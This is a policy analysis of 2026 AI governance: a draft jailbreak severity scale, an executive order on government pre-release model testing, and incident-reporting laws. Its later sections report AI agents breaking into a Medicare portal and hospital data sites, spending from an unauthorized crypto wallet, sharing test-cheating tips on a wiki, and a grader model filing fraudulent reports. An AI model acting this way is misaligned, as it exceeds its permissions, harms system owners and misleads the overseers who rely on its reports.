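Officials and companies had no shared severity scale for jailbreaks in June. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

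Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores. Suppose a prompt makes a model write working attacks on one common type of flaw in web software. The attacks save skilled hackers some time, but getting them takes practice and many retries. Whoever found the prompt has told only the developer.

| Measure | What reviewers judge | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 3 |
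| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack | 1 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

The reviewers then find the level whose range includes 5. Only the highest totals count as critical. If someone posts the prompt online, the discoverability score rises from 0 to its maximum, which raises the total even though the model hasn't changed. If free tools later become able to write the same attacks, capability gain drops to 0, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other measures. Reviewers may raise a calculated level, for example when a developer cannot fix the flaw quickly, but they may not lower it.

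If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same. The scale Anthropic wrote would therefore have supported its own position in June. The rule is still sensible, since withdrawing one product achieves little if attackers can use another. But it doesn't specify what reviewers should compare, so two honest reviewers could assign very different levels to the same jailbreak. They could look only at what the finder got out of the model, as Anthropic did, or estimate what a determined attacker might get, which is closer to what worried officials.

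### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic published a set of commitments to the government:

- Before the broad release of models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to the models and their safeguards. Its own technical staff will work with the government's testers.
- When it learns of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the appropriate agencies and let them test the new safeguards.
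- It will give agencies its threat reports before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order set up.
- It will create teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic presents these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had tested models with the government for nearly two years and had already shared details of its safeguards. On June 10, two days before the controls, Amodei had also called for mandatory outside testing, as Just Security noted. Anthropic might therefore have offered much of this even without the controls.

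The timing suggests that Anthropic also made concessions to get its products back. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" just before he granted partial clearance. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company had two major products off the market and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had little bargaining power. The dedicated teams and the computing power look most like concessions, because they cost money and go well beyond the repair that officials had asked for.

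Only Anthropic made promises. They are fairly credible because Lutnick can impose a new license requirement if he is dissatisfied with the company. The government did not publicly agree to provide evidence before its next order, allow time for a repair, or limit what agencies may do with the information they receive. In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic agreed to report more, but its chance of punishment, q, did not change.

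The promise to report jailbreaks is also limited to "significant" ones, and Anthropic considered Amazon's finding insignificant. Unless the company and the government agree on how to apply the severity scale, Anthropic could keep its promise without reporting a similar finding in the future.

### Warning about someone else's model

Amazon appears to have behaved much as a careful company should. It told Anthropic first, and Jassy made clear to Bessent that his concern extended to the whole industry. The government then acted only against Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion and whose models Amazon sells through its cloud service. Jassy may not have wanted that outcome, but he had no say in it once Bessent had the information.

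Amazon's role did not stay confidential either, and reporters had named the company by June 13. About a week later, Trump said in an interview that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in, according to Business Pundit's *Last week Anthropic was a national security threat*. An engineer told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon employees joked about their company having "snitched". After this, a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model has good reason to tell only the partner, and the government would then learn of the flaw only if the partner reported it.

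A rival, by contrast, is tempted to warn officials, because it has little to lose and a warning could take a competing product off the market for weeks. Nobody has publicly named the other five or more companies that called officials, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them stood to gain.

One reason for rivals to show restraint is that their own models may share the flaw. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), and the model was still on hold in early July. A company that raises an alarm about a competitor may therefore delay its own next release. But this risk discourages honest warnings about industry-wide flaws as much as it discourages malicious warnings.

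Officials could sort good warnings from bad ones more easily if they tested the reported technique on several companies' models before acting. The company giving the warning could also run this test and include the results. With such a comparison on June 11, officials would have known immediately whether the problem affected only Fable 5 or every leading model.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the controls could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reported. He is probably right about companies in Amazon's position. The effect on developers is less clear, because Anthropic got into trouble when officials heard about a flaw from someone else and thought the company was dismissing it, not because it disclosed the flaw. None of the published accounts describes Anthropic taking Amazon's finding to the government before Jassy did. A developer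 in the same position now has a strong reason to report the flaw first, unless it expects to receive the same letter in response.

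## The 2026 executive order and its voluntary framework for early access

On June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government early access to their most capable models so that officials can examine them. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, and they were still doing so when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls.

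### Which models, and who sees them first

The order's review covers only a model's ability to attack computer systems. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, to develop classified tests of this ability and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The Commerce Department, where CAISI does its testing, only advises on the design of the process. Anthropic had particular reason to notice the NSA's authority, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which the company was then fighting in court.

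Unlike Biden's computing threshold, the NSA's tests are classified, so a company has to bring in the government to find out whether its model is covered. There is a good argument for secrecy. If the NSA published the tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could see which abilities worry the NSA most.

The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organizations, such as banks or utilities, that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything similar. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't specify how long the partner stage lasts or what happens if officials find something alarming near the end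 of the 30 days.

Developers and officials choose the partners together. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it was expanding the release of Mythos from roughly 50 organizations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Joint selection could settle disputes like the one over Mythos's recipients before a company releases a model. But Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. A bank with early access has an advantage over one without it, so officials would be distributing something valuable without published rules.

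### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure would share the software vulnerabilities that AI models find. Its staff would check that each reported flaw is real, decide which ones need fixing first and help distribute the patches. They would also "deconflict" scanning. For example, if two companies' models are searching the same hospital software, the clearinghouse could stop them from duplicating work or setting off alarms meant for real attackers.

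The order gave officials until July 2 to form the clearinghouse. In mid-July the White House announced what appears to be the same body, a group that would formally bring together AI developers and providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

This should be the easiest part of the order for AI companies to join, because the flaws they would report are mostly in other people's software. A developer that reports a bug in a bank's payment system has little to fear from a regulator, so its C in the earlier inequality is close to zero, and it may win a customer. The bank has more to lose, because the report shows that its system was vulnerable and when the bank found out.

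### The May draft

Trump had been due to sign a version in May that would have let the government examine models for up to 90 days, but he abandoned it because he didn't want to slow innovation. An even earlier, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

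The difference is large for companies that release a new model every few weeks. If a developer finishes a model every six weeks and the government spends the full 90 days on each, two or three models are always waiting. With a 30-day limit, the developer gets each model back before the next is ready. The shorter limit leaves testers less time for slow work, such as combining several minor flaws into one serious attack, but their results are less likely to describe a model that has already been replaced.

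### What firms get and what they don't

The order asks companies to hand over their most valuable product before anyone else has it. In return, it offers some protection against leaks and a role in designing the process.

| A firm's worry | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals could learn its secrets | Confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property requirements | The actual terms |
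| Someone could steal the model | Cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements | Who pays if a theft happens anyway |
| The process could be unworkable | Agencies design it with developers | Which developers take part |
| Agencies could use the results against it | "Use" requirements | Which uses they rule out |
| Customers or victims could sue | Nothing | |
| Officials could break their promises | Nothing | |

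A strong restriction on "use" would stop the NSA from passing a bad test result to the Pentagon's contracting office or to the officials who administer export controls. But the order requires only "appropriate" restrictions on the access that developers provide, and it doesn't mention enforcement. It also preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Even a strong restriction would be hard for a company to rely on, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

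The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It makes no exception for a company whose agent breaks into an outside system during a test. Prosecutors would usually have to prove intent, so a charge is unlikely, but the company's lawyers would still consider the risk before letting engineers describe the episode to officials.

### The release of GPT-5.6

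OpenAI was the first company to negotiate a release after the order, and it did so before the framework existed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on June 24 that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

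Altman wrote in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relayed a report by The Information. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Lutnick called Altman to warn him against going ahead until more agencies agreed. Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously, because Lutnick had taken Fable 5 off the market earlier that month.

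OpenAI's public statement of June 26 was milder. The company said it had previewed the model for the government and, at the government's request, was limiting the launch to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Telling officials who the partners are is different from asking for their approval. Altman's comment on X fits the memo better. *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, in The Straits Times, reported that he called extensive safety testing a reasonable idea but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also warned that this much government oversight should not become permanent.

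Officials dropped their objections in early July, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. According to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), OpenAI scheduled the general release for July 9. That was 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", approval or clearance, because a company doesn't need one. That describes the order correctly, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or Lutnick's call. Without a clearance, a company also has no decision to cite if officials later change their minds, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

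### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the order's deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went over the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

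Much of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who described the meetings to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, it covers closed-source models (those whose developers keep the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.

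The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd for security, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release but can't recall copies of an open one. The exclusion is easier to defend if open models are less capable, since attackers then gain less from them. But a capability threshold could have exempted weaker open models while still covering any that crossed it. Under the reported definition, a developer could avoid review of a very dangerous model by publishing its weights.

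Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, since later training could make earlier findings obsolete, but it leaves less time to fix problems. Late submission also means that officials may learn nothing about a model during the months when a company uses it only in-house. For those models, the framework does little to replace the repealed reporting duty.

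On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the text or said when it might. It does not appear to have published it since, and officials have announced no revision. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios discussed pre-release testing under the June order at a November meeting of Trump's AI task force, and that participation was still voluntary.

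The government has not published a list of participants either. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. However, a company may have agreed to the process without submitting a model. The clearest public confirmation of a submission is from Altman, who said in early September that OpenAI had given the government its GPT-6 Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

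The argument for classified tests doesn't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. A company deciding whether to take part would learn a lot from the number of days an agency has to respond, the procedure for a disagreement and the limits on how officials may use a result, while foreign hackers would learn little. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and a coalition of groups from the left and right each asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules. A smaller developer may not learn that its next model is covered until after it has planned the launch.

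### Britain's place in the queue

The order did not make clear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

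Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organizations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That testing could be consistent with the official's description of the policy if American testers had seen Astra first.

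An institute that gets a model late loses most of its chance to change it. Suppose a developer sets aside 30 days for outside testing. If the US and British governments test at the same time, each has 30 days. If US agencies go first and take 25 days, the British have five, unless the developer delays its launch. Five days might be enough to find a simple jailbreak, but probably not to find a deep flaw and persuade the company to restructure its safeguards, as Anthropic once did after joint testing by the two governments. After release, the institute can still study the model and warn about flaws, but people will already be using it.

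American users also lose the benefit of a second team that could catch flaws the first one misses. If each government's testers independently find 60 percent of a model's serious flaws, together they miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), while the Americans alone would miss 40 percent. The real difference is smaller because the two teams work closely together and would find many of the same flaws.

The administration's argument for going first has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is dangerous in anyone's hands, and each extra recipient adds a risk of theft. But the argument is stronger against sharing with many commercial partners than against sharing with a close ally's testing agency. It also isn't a reason for the two agencies to start on different days if both follow the same security rules.

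The administration withdrew the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the Telegraph's October 11 report that American developers could again give the institute early access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The episode was still a problem for a company planning a launch, because an informal request, and then its informal withdrawal, had changed who could see its model before release.

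### How voluntary is it?

The order's clause against licensing only bars agencies from treating the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. They can still require a license under another law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick sent a letter requiring one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law. The letter may have been unlawful for other reasons, but it didn't violate the clause.

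A company that declines to take part therefore faces the same government powers as before, and probably more suspicion. Commerce could restrict its model after release. The Pentagon could stop buying from it or, if the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 procurement law stands, might try to designate it a supply-chain risk. Refusing an optional test would be weaker grounds for that designation than refusing a contract term. Officials who publicly accused Anthropic of recklessness could make the same accusation against a company that skipped the review, especially if its model later caused harm. One law firm's analysis, published by Mondaq, concludes that participation may be closer to "de facto mandatory" because of national security scrutiny and potential damage to a company's reputation. No company is publicly known to have refused, so there is no known example of a penalty.

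Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving officials a say in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. No evidence has emerged that officials have used partner selection this way. If they did, a company would have no published criteria to cite and no right under the order to challenge the choice. A formal licensing system would burden companies more, but it would normally give a rejected applicant reasons and a chance to appeal.

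The threat of a government restriction pushes a developer to take part only if doing so makes a restriction enough less likely to justify the wait. Suppose waiting for the review costs a developer $100 million, a restriction after release would cost it $500 million, and the developer sees a 30 percent chance of a restriction if it declines. If the review would cut that chance to 5 percent, taking part saves an expected $125 million (0.25 × $500 million), which is more than the wait costs. If the review would cut it only to 20 percent, taking part saves an expected $50 million, and the developer does better to decline.

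Anthropic's experience suggests the smaller benefit, because government testing before Fable 5's launch didn't protect it from the export controls. OpenAI's experience is more encouraging, because it accepted a limited preview and released its model generally about two weeks later. But OpenAI also had a better relationship with the administration, so another company can't be sure that cooperation was the reason for the quick release.

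In a June strategy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI called for a stricter system, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that commercial interest explains part of this, since large companies can afford a compulsory review more easily than small ones, and cheap Chinese models might fail it. That is plausible, and OpenAI may also prefer a legal duty with a known tester to another call from a cabinet secretary in the week of a launch.

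## Incident reports: late notices in 2026 and the laws that set deadlines

Executive Order 14409 asks for access to models before their release, but it doesn't require a company to tell anyone when a model breaks into someone else's computers. In 2026 such break-ins happened repeatedly, mostly during tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. No US law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), so the company largely chose whom to tell and when. Of the delays that followed, the one in Australia drew the most anger from a government.

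### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got the server to carry out instructions without a password, then retrieved both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures on health care, not patients' histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

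Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the breach. OpenAI found it only when it went back through billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by August 12. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. On September 10 OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, where staff worried that OpenAI might go public before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24.

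OpenAI documented the break-in 54 days after it happened and told Australia 29 days later. Australia told the public another 14 days later, a total of 97 days after the break-in.

OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said staff chose the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, which he admitted was "not good enough" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). That choice fits OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which prefers security mailboxes for reporting flaws in other people's software. Such a mailbox suits a researcher who has spotted a flaw, but it was a poor choice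 here because OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw to enter a government system.

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before the email. OpenAI could have raised the breach in person then, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about it yet.

Albanese set up a task force and a rapid review, and on November 10 his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to require AI companies to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, and to create a regulator that can impose "significant penalties", according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The legislation is due in 2027. Companies that report on time will probably get some protection from penalties, but it was still unclear in November how long they will have to report, according to HeadTopics' *Australia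 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI will probably escape punishment. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police told parliament only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The consequences of the company's late notice are therefore mainly embarrassment and a law that it now says it would welcome.

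The embarrassment may have improved OpenAI's reporting. Kwon said the company would now notify an affected party even before it fully understood what had happened, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Albanese had criticized OpenAI for being slow and for using a public inbox, not for coming forward, which gave the company a reason to report sooner. The faster notice also depended on new monitoring that sets off an alarm if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't during a test.

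### Other disclosures in 2026

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misalignment, in which a model ignored instructions or acted in ways its developer had not authorized and would not have wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four intrusions into real systems during tests. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that the first disclosure covered three organizations.

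The table compares the Medicare breach with other cases. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited here.

| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 19 | by August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| OpenAI: New South Wales | — | — | within 48 hours | October |
| OpenAI: unnamed government's hospital data | June | — | — | October |
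| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | — | October |
| OpenAI: German wiki | about two months, including June | — | European Commission, date undisclosed | September 4, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | — | — | July |
| OpenAI model in a British government test | from July 25 | August 3 | the government found it on July 28 | August 4 |
| OpenAI models in a contractor's test | — | July 29 | — | August 4 |
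| Anthropic: four intrusions during tests | — | — | — | July 30 to September 9 |

OpenAI's own records contained evidence of some of these cases for months. In the wallet case, a model found a funded cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and made an unauthorized payment to finish a task. Its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission and the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the hospital case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader, another AI model, marked some of the resulting answers correct. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all evaluation runs and all reinforcement learning training.

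The German wiki incident was a different kind of failure because people at OpenAI apparently knew about it. Agents used a nearly abandoned programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits, many of which shared tips for cheating on tests OpenAI had set. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, and the researchers who exposed it took this as a sign that employees had shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied such pressure but did not say when it had learned of the activity.

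OpenAI said it considered the wiki a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such cases (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). There was no agreed standard, but the company's choice of category mattered. It had announced the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the month it happened.

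Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the story broke. This makes the report weaker evidence that a legal duty is more effective than a letter at getting answers from companies.

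In the British case, a government knew first. Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained them within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3, according to the account the company published the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Models had gone beyond the bounds of the test in 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another laboratory's. Even a capable government office with no reputation to protect in the matter took six days to tell the developer, which makes a week of checking look reasonable, but not 29 days.

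Disclosures can also help other firms look for their own failures. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face attack, the company reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

### Three legal duties

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report incidents. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's reporting requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for violating it since August 2026.

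| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "critical safety incident" | modeled on California's | "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | the Commission's AI Office |
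| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Employees who report | protection for safety staff | general state labor law | EU whistleblower directive |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
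- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion in property, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

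The Medicare breach fits none of these, since nobody was hurt. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the year's incidents. The fourth category comes closest, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion. For example, on October 6 an OpenAI model that was grading other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The company's lawyers would be the first to judge whether that "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

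California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is the closest American replacement for Biden's reporting requirement, although the summaries go to the state rather than the federal government.

California's public records law does not apply to incident reports or to these summaries. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined findings each year, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. But the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The attorney general also enforces the penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so a company that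 reports an incident is giving information to an official who can sue it.

New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position. In the EU, officials must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive under the AI Act.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay". The deadlines of two and 15 days that Nolan attributes to it come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The time starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model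 caused the harm is enough, so the company can't wait until it has finished investigating.

### One incident under all three laws

Suppose a company sells the same model in California, New York and the EU. On March 1, 2027, during an internal test, an agent built on that model breaks into the network of a hospital in Munich and changes the surgery schedule. One patient's operation starts late, and the patient suffers lasting injury. On March 29 the company's staff find the intrusion in old logs. On April 5 the hospital confirms that the change delayed the operation.

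| Duty | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | staff find the intrusion, March 29 | April 3 |
| New York | the hospital confirms the injury, April 5 | April 8 |
| California | the hospital confirms the injury, April 5 | April 20 |
| EU code, serious harm to health | the hospital confirms the injury, April 5 | April 20 |

California's deadline would move up to April 13 if "discovering" the incident meant finding the intrusion rather than learning that it had injured someone. SB 53 does not specify which definition applies. The law sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. If the staff realized on March 29 that the altered schedule still put patients in imminent danger, the company would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

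If the surgery had gone ahead on time, neither state would require a report. The company would have to report only to the AI Office, by April 3, and only if the break-in counted as serious. The Medicare breach was this kind of incident.

### Employees who report

A company can miss any of these deadlines without consequence if nobody outside it learns of the incident. An employee willing to talk raises d in the earlier inequality, the chance that outsiders learn of an incident the company keeps quiet about.

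SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, and forbids contracts that prevent such warnings. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings, and an employee who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney's fees. But the act covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a breach in the logs might not be protected.

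The RAISE Act has no comparable section, but New York's general labor law protects employees in any industry who tell a supervisor or public body about activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, for example when they have reported to the authorities and nobody has acted.

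The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki would have had a weak claim under SB 53, because reporters are not on its list of recipients and a message board full of cheating tips is hard to present as a catastrophic risk. They could point to OpenAI's policy against retaliating against employees who raise concerns. But if executives did press them to keep quiet, the policy would have offered little reassurance, because the same executives administer it.

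### What a deadline achieves

A deadline of 15 days from August 12 would have required OpenAI to report to Australia by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents, since searching billions of old runs will turn up more to report. Lawmakers who want early warnings need to require monitoring as well.

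The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost contracts, and regulators have a 10 percent chance of finding out anyway. California's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of $900 million adds $90 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but even a tenth of the EU's would add $9 million, which is more than the company would lose by reporting.

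The best evidence that deadlines produce reports comes from data protection. In May 2018 the EU began requiring organizations to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 reports in roughly the first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. Fewer than one in 200 cases ended in a fine or a formal improvement plan, so organizations learned that they could report without much risk.

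A deadline has much less effect if nobody enforces it. Services Australia, which waited 83 days to hear from OpenAI, has 30 days by law to assess a suspected data breach. Auditors found that it had reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). A government agency probably fears fines less than a company does, so this is better evidence about weak enforcement than about deadlines backed by large penalties.

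There is also good evidence that companies redefine incidents to avoid reporting them. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. This made a reportable theft look like ordinary security research. Uber's customers learned of the breach a year later, and a jury convicted Sullivan in 2022.

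Other companies report, but in language that conceals the problem. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined four technology companies for playing down intrusions in their public filings. One of them, Unisys, had told investors that its cyber risks were hypothetical when it knew hackers had already broken in twice.

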